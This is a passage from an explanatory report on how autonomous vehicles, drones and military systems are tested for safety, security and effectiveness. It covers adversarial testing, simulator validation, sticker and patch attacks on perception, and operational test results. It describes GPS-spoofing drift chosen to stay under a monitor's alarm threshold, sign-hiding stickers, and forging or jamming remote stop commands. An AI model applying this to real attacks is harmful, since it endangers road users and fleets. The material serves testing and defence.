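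Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. They found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the system's developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. The comparison became part of the certification case on which RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X. Later work extended the method to cars.

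Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a search program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to produce only likely ones and never cause a failure. The miss-distance penalty helps, but for some systems nobody can define a sensible distance to failure. The two researchers used an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there, and it found collisions with a crossing pedestrian without the penalty.

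A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. Finding a crash provides an example to study, but not an estimate of how often the system crashes overall.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. The researchers started with a traffic model built from recordings of ordinary driving, then trained a neural network to decide when one of the surrounding cars should make a hostile move, such as cutting in, and with what probability. At all other moments the traffic behaved normally. The traffic model gave the ordinary probability of each manoeuvre, so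 the researchers could reweight every crash.

Dangerous moments are rare in driving, so a network that trains on all the data learns very little about crashes. "Dense" learning discards the uneventful moments. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data did not.

In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic and 3.21 of every thousand in the trained traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the reweighted crash rates from the trained traffic agreed with the results by type of crash and by severity.

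They then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. On one track, 156 tests gave the same precision as a calculated 25 million tests in ordinary traffic, a speed-up of roughly 160,000 times. That result is harder to check because nobody could run 25 million track tests for comparison.

The method went wrong in one of the team's own variants. When the network learned only from traffic it was controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. This would be expected if the sampler had concentrated on some crashes and neglected others. The team noticed the error because they could compare the estimate with the result from plain sampling, which testers who use the method to avoid plain sampling will not have.

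"Unbiased" here also means faithful to the traffic model. The study varied other vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six layers engineers commonly use to describe a scenario. It left out other layers, such as weather.

### Simulators that learn from video

Later work has improved the statistics and widened the range of situations tested. The 2026 importance-sampling paper gives error guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs, though no guarantee can correct for a sampler that never draws a failure mode. *RiskFlow* (2026) steers an existing traffic generator towards dangerous encounters without retraining it.

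A recording of a real drive stays the same even if the software under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, so testers need a closed loop, in which the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of the practitioners studied raised the lack of dynamic simulation as a problem. Learned world models address this by generating the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement. *ZYT-World* (2026) does this frame by frame for seven cameras, and Xiaomi feeds generated scenes to its own driving software, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026).

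Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, to produce camera and lidar data. Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, so Waymo's engineers can simulate situations its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route.

This helps engineers test situations missing from their lists, since they can now request a strange scene by describing it in a sentence, although someone still has to think of it. It helps much less with estimating rates, because importance sampling requires the real probability of each situation, and generating a scene doesn't show how likely it is.

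### Checking a simulator against reality

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead: false confidence, when a real failure doesn't appear in simulation, and false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality. The most direct check is to run the same concrete scenarios in simulation and in the real world and compare the verdicts.

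Fremont and colleagues did this with their right turn. Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and fourteen of the fifteen runs of cases that had passed were safe. In the exception, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres, measured between centres. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand. But when the team reran the simulation with the timings recorded on the track, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulation left out a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

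Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the cause of such gaps with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared real runs with full simulation and with two setups that mixed real and simulated elements. In one, the real car received simulated sensor data. In the other, they added virtual obstacles to the car's real sensor data. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road.

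| Driving software and course | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overstated the camera-based software's failures on one course and understated them on the other, so no single correction factor could fix both errors. When the researchers gave the lidar-based software the exact positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded, so its failures had come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

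These numbers are small. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, chance would produce a split as uneven as the first row's less than one time in a hundred, but one as uneven as the second row's about one time in thirteen. The tests also used a model car in a room, which is very different from a taxi in traffic.

Most learned simulators have not been publicly checked even this much. Waymo's announcement includes no measured comparison with real drives. Xiaomi scores its generated video by its statistical resemblance to real video, which does not show whether the driving software would pass and fail the same tests in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 measured it in more than one of four respects: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

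Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to validate their simulators. UN News (2026) reported that the UN vehicle rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It requires manufacturers to document their simulator's assumptions and known limitations, keep every version used for certification, and justify how far they allow simulated results to differ from reality. The assessment then defines the range of conditions in which simulated results count as evidence.

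The hardest requirement is that the scenarios used to validate the simulator must be sufficient for it to perform the same way in scenarios outside that set. The simulator therefore has a coverage problem too, and it is worst for the dangerous situations that nobody can stage on a track.

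## How is security tested when an attacker chooses the conditions?

Crash counts and simulated failure rates measure how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. If low sun blinds a car's camera and causes a crash in one right turn in a million, someone standing at the junction with a bright lamp might cause that crash at every turn.

The attacker changes how often each situation occurs, without altering the car. If they can produce one situation in which the car always fails, the failure rate for their victims is 100%, however many safe miles the fleet has driven. The cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, and their failures are no longer independent.

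Security engineers therefore estimate how difficult an attack would be instead of how often it happens. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, describes rating an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access it needs, and weighing these against the harm it could cause. A rating can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes tools for the attack, because an amateur might then need only an afternoon to develop what took a specialist six months.

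### From threat model to retest

A security test starts with a threat model, a written description of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. For the pharmacy's drone, the attacker might be a thief who knows the route and owns a radio transmitter. Testers would need a different threat model for a foreign intelligence service that can bribe a supplier, and passing a test against the thief is no evidence that the drone would withstand the intelligence service. Testers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the system's inner workings and "black-box" if they can only watch what it does.

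Testers then list the entry points. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight on a typical military system for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Three of them let an attacker corrupt the training data or the model before anyone uses it. For a civilian vehicle or drone, the list might look like this:

| Entry point | What an attacker might change | What testers check |
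|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Objects, markings or light in view | Whether other sensors contradict the false reading |
| Satellite positioning | The reported position or time | How far the vehicle strays before an alarm |
| Radio links | Commands and status messages | Whether the vehicle obeys an altered or copied message |
| Remote access | Instructions from servers or staff accounts | How much one stolen password controls |
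| Training data | The examples the system learns from | Where the examples came from |
| Suppliers | Parts or code, before delivery | Whether they match what the supplier approved |
| Updates | Software for the whole fleet | Whether vehicles refuse unapproved or outdated versions |

In a penetration test, specialists try these entry points with the owner's permission, often using the design documents, and report how they got in. A red-team exercise is closer to a real attack. The red team has a goal, such as making the drone deliver a parcel to the wrong garden, and may combine several weaknesses to reach it while the drone's operators go about their normal work. The Pentagon's cyber testing sequence, as Bastian describes it, puts cooperative searches for weaknesses before adversarial ones. This order makes sense because the client learns very little if the red team gets in right away through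 an obvious weakness.

The owner then repairs the weaknesses, and the testers try again. RAND estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. It gives no typical time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. The retest should include the attack that worked before and new attacks designed to get around the repair.

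If a red team fails to get in, testers still cannot report a failure rate. The zero-failure bound requires trials that resemble normal use, and attackers are not a random sample. The result shows only that this team found no way in with the time, budget and access it had.

UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to new cars in the European Union, requires much of this sequence for approval. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. They must assess each vehicle type against a list of threats that includes false satellite-positioning messages, test their protections, and report on attacks to the approval authority at least once a year. Many use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this. Neither document sets a level of attack that a car must withstand, so one approved car may be much harder to break into than another.

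### False positions

An attacker can jam a drone's satellite positioning by drowning out the signal, or spoof it by replacing the signal with a counterfeit. Jamming is easier to notice because the satellite position disappears. A monitor can compare the satellite position with an estimate from the drone's motion sensors, but it has to tolerate some disagreement because the error in that estimate grows during the flight. If the monitor lets the gap grow by one metre per second, an attacker who shifts the false position slightly more slowly can move the drone almost 300 metres in a five-minute flight without triggering an alarm. Testers therefore need to try slow shifts as well as sudden jumps.

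Vehicles can also navigate without satellites. DARPA's RACER programme developed off-road vehicles that navigate by sensing the terrain, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Spoofed satellite signals can't give such a vehicle a false position, but it depends more on learned perception, which attackers can fool in other ways.

### Adversarial inputs

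An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a learned model give a wrong answer. The attacker calculates which pixel changes move the model's output most towards the wrong answer, makes them, and repeats. In a digital image, the changes can be too small for a person to see. Changes printed on a sticker have to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so they are usually bold and strange-looking.

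DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme worked on defences against such inputs. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's products, including a software platform for testing defences, a toolbox of attacks and defences for developers, and a collection of photographs called APRICOT. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, each designed to make an object detector detect an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places.

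When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, the patches made their target detectors report the intended object in 23% to 50% of cases, depending on the detector. In the photographs, this fell to between 3% and 17%. But the same detectors reported some false object in 20% to 43% of the photographs, and if a car brakes for a false object, it hardly matters whether it was the intended one.

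### Stickers against production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three attacks that use stickers to make a sign invisible to a camera, and designed the stickers using publicly available models. They then drove four recent cars past the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, testing 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign three times each.

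In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, the attack worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the ones used to design them.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the camera had recognized it for only a second. To hide a sign from those cars, a sticker had to fool the camera at every look. If a sticker succeeds in 90% of looks, and the looks are independent, it hides the sign through ten looks only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because the camera has to be fooled only once. A fake sign that fools the camera in 10% of looks will register at least once in ten looks 65% of the time.

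A newer attack with a much higher success rate made cars register false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving cars with commercial recognition systems past altered signs ten times per scenario. It reports that the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of the runs. Both studies judged success by what the car displayed, so neither measured whether a car would then drive dangerously.

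The 6.67% is also an average over different combinations, and an attacker would not choose among them at random. Both of Wang and colleagues' successes involved stop signs and the same car model. An attacker who knew this would use one of those two stickers on that model, a combination that worked every time in the tests.

### What a certificate guarantees

Most defences block the attacks their designers had in mind. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to a particular input below a certain size, whatever method is used to make it, can alter the model's answer. The most widely applicable version is randomized smoothing, which, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), can be used with any classifier without modifying it.

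The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the guaranteed radius is

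r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower bound and the guarantee holds with high probability.

This radius is tiny compared with the change a sticker makes to an image. It is measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to the pixels' colour values, with three values per pixel, each from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, nearly three times the radius of 0.64. The guarantee covers faint changes spread across the image, but not a patch the size of a dinner plate.

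Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certified answer can also be wrong. The certified radius is the distance within which the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. A model that called every image a stop sign would get a certificate for each one. If a sticker has already made the model read a stop sign as a speed limit, the system may well certify the speed limit. Ordinary certificates also don't cover rotated images or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which changes won't alter the answer, and can search elsewhere.

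Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". That seems too harsh when the attacker can make only small digital changes, because the proof then covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the criticism is fair when a certificate is offered as protection against stickers.

Certification is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 standard test images took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or almost two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster and certifies more images correctly than standard smoothing, but it could still take more than ten seconds per camera frame. Certifying against larger changes also remains difficult. In the same paper's comparison, an earlier method gave correct, certified answers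 for 69.8% of small images when the colour changes could add up to 0.5, but only 29.2% when they could add up to 3, the equivalent of one pixel going from black to white.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Uncertified defences can handle larger patches, often by finding the patch and covering it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared such defences on 94 kinds of patch, most of them tested on images of pedestrians. They scored detectors on average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. Patches reduced the average score to 31 out of 100, and the best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77.

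A defence called PAD came close, at 76, but needed about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels 400 metres. PAD's results also show how much a score depends on the choice of attacks. *PAD* (2024) reports that, on APRICOT, 2.27% of attacks got past PAD and very slightly fewer got past a rival defence, SAC. In Zheng and colleagues' larger comparison, SAC scored only 61. SAC had been trained on APRICOT's patches, which probably improved its result there. The larger comparison also used patches that hide people, whereas APRICOT's patches make detectors see objects that aren't there.

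These scores all come from patches made without regard to the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks around each defence, they found that the attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, although some held up better than others. This has been the usual outcome for years. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) got around 13 published defences by studying how each one worked and building an attack to suit it. *RedPhys* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models on physical-world tasks and found that neither larger models nor any of the filters it tried gave general protection.

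The GARD programme aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack. It ended in fiscal 2024, after passing some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, had earlier said in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that he doubted anyone could find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He hoped instead for shared tools that would spread each new defence quickly.

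### SABER's field exercises

SABER, GARD's successor in this area, tests whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work on a complete military system outdoors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) notes that most earlier research gave attackers unrestricted access to the model and perfect control of its inputs. SABER's red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance and must cope with glare, weather and awkward viewing angles. The team can combine physical objects, hacking and radio interference.

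The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a driverless ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make drones fail their missions. Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the attack's time and cost on a normalized scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The target is for R to rise by 20% by the third experiment.

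If an attack slows a vehicle from 10 miles per hour to 6, P is 0.6. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, halving the cost raises R by about 19%, nearly enough to meet the target, without slowing the vehicle any further. Counting cost makes sense because an attack that costs less is a real danger, but a higher R doesn't necessarily mean greater damage. Average speed is also an odd measure of security, since a vehicle that sensibly stops whenever its sensors disagree would score badly.

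DARPA has awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, but DARPA has not published results from the exercises. SABER covers only attacks on a system's AI, so it excludes taking over the steering directly and presumably also forging the command that stops the vehicle.

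### Attacking the stop command

A remote stop command gives an attacker two opportunities. Forging it can halt a whole fleet, and blocking it leaves a misbehaving vehicle running.

Forged emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions of Poland in August 2023, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The trains had human drivers, but the signal acted on the brakes directly. Super Punch's *The "cyberattack" on Poland's railway* (2023) quotes a Wired report that the radio system had no encryption or authentication for these commands. Intelligence services suspected Russian sabotage, while a cybersecurity website said it was probably a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). A threat model limited to hostile states might therefore have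 left out the actual attackers.

Authentication makes commands much harder to forge. The operator's computer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each command, and the vehicle checks the signature before obeying. Ideally, the vehicle holds only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who takes one vehicle apart can't forge commands to stop all the others.

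A valid signature doesn't show that a command is new, because an attacker can record a genuine stop command and play it back the next day. Designers usually number the commands and have the vehicle reject any number it has already received. This fails if the attacker blocked the original, since the vehicle never received that number, so the command also needs an expiry time. The vehicle then needs a trustworthy clock, and if it sets the clock from satellite signals, an attacker can spoof them.

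An attacker can jam the link so that the operator's stop command never reaches the vehicle. The standard defense is to make the vehicle stop when it loses contact. For example, the operator sends a signed "continue" message every second, and the vehicle stops if several in a row fail to arrive. Jamming can then no longer keep the vehicle running, but anyone with a jammer can stop it without forging a message.

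The time limit is a compromise even when nobody is attacking. If one message in a hundred is lost at random, each car will miss three in a row about once every million seconds, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would make about 86 needless stops a day if it ran around the clock. Waiting for five missed messages would cut this to about one every four months, but a car at 30 miles per hour would travel 67 metres instead of 40 before reacting. Real losses cluster in tunnels and behind tall buildings, so needless stops would be more common than these figures suggest.

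Stricter checks on the stop command also raise the chance that a vehicle rejects a genuine one, for example because the operator's key has expired. A sensible compromise is to require less proof to stop a vehicle than to restart it. Another is to limit how many vehicles one command can stop, although this slows the response when a bad update affects the whole fleet. The default response to a lost signal should depend on whether stopping or continuing would do more harm. Stopping may suit a weapon searching for targets, but a fleet of taxis that all brake at once could block ambulances across a city.

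A security test should try both blocking a vehicle's link to keep it moving and using a transmitter to halt vehicles, with the same settings for each, because a change that helps against one attack can make the other easier. Testers can measure how far a vehicle travels after they block its link and how many vehicles one transmitter can halt. They also need to test the switches and brakes that carry out the stop command, which can fail without any attacker.

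## How is effectiveness tested, and when does it conflict with safety?

Testers find out whether a system is effective mainly through operational tests, in which typical users carry out realistic tasks with it, against an opponent if they will face one in service. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests for major US weapons and reports the results to Congress each year.

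Effectiveness can conflict with safety. A drone that never takes off has no accidents, but it is also useless. Testers therefore have to count both the tasks a system fails to do and the harm it causes.

### What an operational test adds

A laboratory test usually measures one component under controlled conditions. Engineers might show the pharmacy drone's vision system 10,000 photographs and count how many landing markers it finds. This is cheap, repeatable and good for comparing two versions of the software. An operational test would instead use a measure of effectiveness, which is a number tied to the mission's purpose. The pharmacy needs patients to get their medicines, so the measure could be the share of parcels that reach the right patient undamaged within 30 minutes.

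CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate with operational performance. For example, a new vision system might find more markers but take several seconds longer per image, so the drone hovers until its battery runs low and flies home without delivering the parcel.

The users also change. Engineers who built the drone know its quirks, but a pharmacist has only the normal training and has customers waiting. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon test weapons in repeated rounds with continuing input from users, which should reveal some of these problems before the final test.

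Autonomous systems have to work in clutter and bad weather, and military ones also have to work against people trying to defeat them. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires confidence that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test jammer that stays in the same field every day doesn't represent an adaptive adversary, because a real opponent would move the jammer after seeing a drone fly around it.

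For systems that learn from data, testers also need examples the developers have never seen, because developers could otherwise tune the system to the test. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers. The set must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. Otherwise a high score would be little evidence of how the system performs in new conditions.

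Performance can fall sharply outside the laboratory. The lidar-based model car passed every simulated run on a difficult course but failed half the real ones. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that tries out commercial technology, tested attack drones in Alaska. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes the problems the trial exposed.

### Designing a small test

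Suppose the pharmacy wants a drone that completes 95% of its deliveries and would consider 80% too low. The testers choose three factors that they expect to affect the result, and two levels of each:

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Light | Strong |
| Landing place | Open garden | Shared courtyard |
| Satellite positioning | Clear | Jammed |

That makes eight combinations. Six flights in each gives 48 in total, with 24 in strong wind, 24 in a courtyard and 24 under jamming. Every flight provides information about all three factors, which is more efficient than testing each factor separately.

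The testers set the pass mark before the first flight, at no more than four failed deliveries. If f is the chance that a delivery fails, and flights are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(48, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k flights fail. A drone that fails 20% of the time has a 2.5% chance of passing, and one that fails 5% of the time has a 91% chance. With only one flight per combination and no failures allowed, the bad drone would pass 17% of the time and the good one would fail 34% of the time.

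A drone can pass on its total score and still have a serious weakness. If all four failures happened in a courtyard, in strong wind and under jamming, the drone would pass despite failing four of its six flights in those conditions. If failures occurred at random, all four would fall in the same combination of conditions in only about one in 1,600 such tests, so the testers should report that combination separately. The overall score also doesn't predict the drone's success rate in service, because strong winds and jammers are presumably much less common there than in the test.

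This design doesn't work well with an adaptive opponent. If the person running the jammer learns from each flight, the flights are no longer independent and the formula no longer holds. One solution is to run the 48 flights with fixed jamming, then hold a separate round in which the opponent can choose when and where to interfere.

### An unmanned minesweeper

The US Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a crewless boat that tows a magnetic cable and a noise generator to set off mines. It follows planned tracks while a remote operator watches its radar and cameras. According to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, the boat worked as designed against a limited set of surrogate mines. But when crews used it from a littoral combat ship, the small warship meant to carry it, its availability was 0.29, meaning it was ready for use roughly 29% of the time.

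DOT&E judged the system not operationally suitable. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, training and other things that determine whether users can keep a system working. The office reports it separately from effectiveness, but a ship waiting to enter a mined strait needs both. If four boats broke down independently, all four would be out of action about a quarter of the time. If they shared technicians and spare parts, that may well happen more often.

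The boat is part of a larger mine-clearing package that includes a laser detector and a mine neutralizer carried by helicopters. The Navy fielded the detector and neutralizer in 2016 without a full operational test. Marine Corps Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) quotes a 2016 DOT&E report that found the neutralizer could not deal with most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios.

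DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the Navy ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal 2025, and that the data it supplied from fleet use were too limited for DOT&E to determine effectiveness. In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified the package, together with other mine-clearing forces, to replace older minesweeping ships and helicopters in the Middle East. Caudle, the Navy's top officer, has defended the package as very good, according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026).

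Caudle could be right. A lack of data doesn't show that the package fails, and an unmanned boat keeps sailors out of the minefield. But we can't estimate from the public evidence how many mines the package would leave behind, and the captain of the next ship needs to know that.

### A guided bomb

Tests of the Small Diameter Bomb II produced clearer figures. The crew chooses the target, so the bomb would probably count as semi-autonomous under Pentagon policy, but its seeker locates and identifies the target after release. DOT&E reported that early in an operational test that began in June 2018, the Air Force released 21 bombs in the normal attack mode and six failed to hit the intended target as planned. The success rate was 71%, but the small sample gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 48% to 89%.

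By December 2019 the Air Force had released 59 bombs. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* records that this phase of testing included satellite jamming, a commanded abort and an exclusion zone that the bomb must not attack. Testers also checked that the crew could override the zone to hit a target. Testing both the zone and the override is sensible because crews may need to lift the restriction for a necessary attack, but it offers little protection if they can lift it too easily.

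The Navy later needed nine attempts over 17 months to complete its last two test events with the F/A-18E/F fighter. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the causes of delay included bad weather, a weapon malfunction and trouble loading the right encryption keys. Only one of the two events was successful. Range safety rules had also prevented operational tests from releasing the bomb at the full distance it was required to achieve, so no operational test has shown whether it works at that range.

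CNAS recommends broader safety policies for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems because the failure of an uncrewed machine poses a different risk to human lives. This is a good argument for letting testers lose a few drones over open water, but it is weaker for a glide bomb, which can kill someone outside the test range even though it carries no crew.

DOT&E judged four of the 11 systems it could assess in fiscal 2025 to be operationally effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. These figures cover all kinds of weapons and military software. A result that low would occur by chance about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed, so it is not strong evidence of a decline. The office rated 16 of 26 sets of tests as fully adequate, and it was short of staff after a reorganization.

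### What counts as a pass

Some autonomous systems do pass. Shield AI announced that its V-BAT 5.3 drone had met every key requirement in four days of flights from a US Coast Guard cutter (ASDNews, *Shield AI's New V-BAT Passes Operational Evaluation with USCG*, 2025). This is better evidence than a factory demonstration because the Coast Guard tested the drone aboard one of its own ships, but the test was short. If it had included 20 flights without a failure, it would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

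A manufacturer's demonstration provides less evidence of effectiveness than an operational test. In a vendor-led test in September 2024, an Army drone launched from a helicopter, received new tasks in flight and landed automatically. DOT&E still did not assess its effectiveness, because the programme was immature and had done no operational testing.

### Missed targets and wrong targets

The definition of failure in Directive 3000.09 addresses weapons that are safe but useless. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but they can't do this by "never engaging targets", because the weapon must still carry out its mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable collateral damage.

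Suppose a system defends a base against attack drones by scoring every approaching object and firing if the score is above a threshold. Of every 1,000 objects, 100 are attackers, with an average score of 3, and 900 are birds and friendly aircraft, with an average score of 0. Each group's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

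Raising the threshold slightly saves a few friendly aircraft and lets through a few more attackers. The best threshold, t, is where the cost of the extra misses equals the saving:

100 × C_miss × f_attacker(t) = 900 × C_wrong × f_other(t)

C_miss and C_wrong are the costs of missing one attacker and of shooting at one wrong object, and the two f terms are the heights of the score curves at t. For these curves, f_attacker(t)/f_other(t) is exp(3t − 4.5), which gives

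t = 1.5 + ⅓ × ln(9 × C_wrong/C_miss)

| Cost of a wrong target, if a miss costs 1 | Best threshold | Attackers missed, of 100 | Wrong targets, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 6 | 64 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.77 | 78 | 0.07 |

The first row might suit a ship far out at sea, where the other objects are nearly all birds and a wrong shot wastes a little ammunition, and the last a base beside a civilian airport. The system is the same in both places, but near the airport its best setting lets through 78 of 100 attackers. The total penalty for both kinds of error there is 85, compared with 100 for switching the system off, so it is hardly worth having.

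A better detector eases the conflict between safety and effectiveness because it can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold only trades one for the other. Suppose a wrong target is considered ten times as bad as a miss. If attackers scored 4 on average instead of 3, the best threshold would miss 19 attackers instead of 50, and wrong targets would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. Changing the threshold of a run-time monitor likewise only trades false alarms for missed problems.

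The mix of objects matters as much as the costs. Testers usually fill a range with targets because each test day is expensive. In the example, about 2% of the system's shots on such a range go to wrong targets at a threshold of 3.00. If the same system guards a base where only 10 of every 1,000 objects are attackers, the share rises to 21%, even though the detector is just as accurate. A change in the mix alone can therefore make a system perform worse in the field than in the laboratory.

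Many people would object to weighing a civilian aircraft against missed drones. The directive's wording suggests setting a limit on wrong targets instead, then hitting as many attackers as that limit allows. With a limit of one wrong target per 10,000 objects, this system would hit only a quarter of the attackers. If the mission required it to hit 80%, it would also shoot at about 140 wrong targets per 10,000 objects. No threshold meets both requirements, so the commander would need a better detector or a narrower task, such as firing only when nearby airspace is closed. The directive sets no number for an "acceptable" level, so the choice is left to the people who approve each weapon.

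Checking such a limit takes far more testing than checking whether the weapon hits its targets. Even if none of the 59 bombs had hit a wrong target, the result would show only that such errors happen in less than about 5% of releases.

### Testing people and machines together

Many systems propose an action for a person to approve. Improving such a system can make the system and the person together perform worse, because people check its proposals less carefully when they trust it more.

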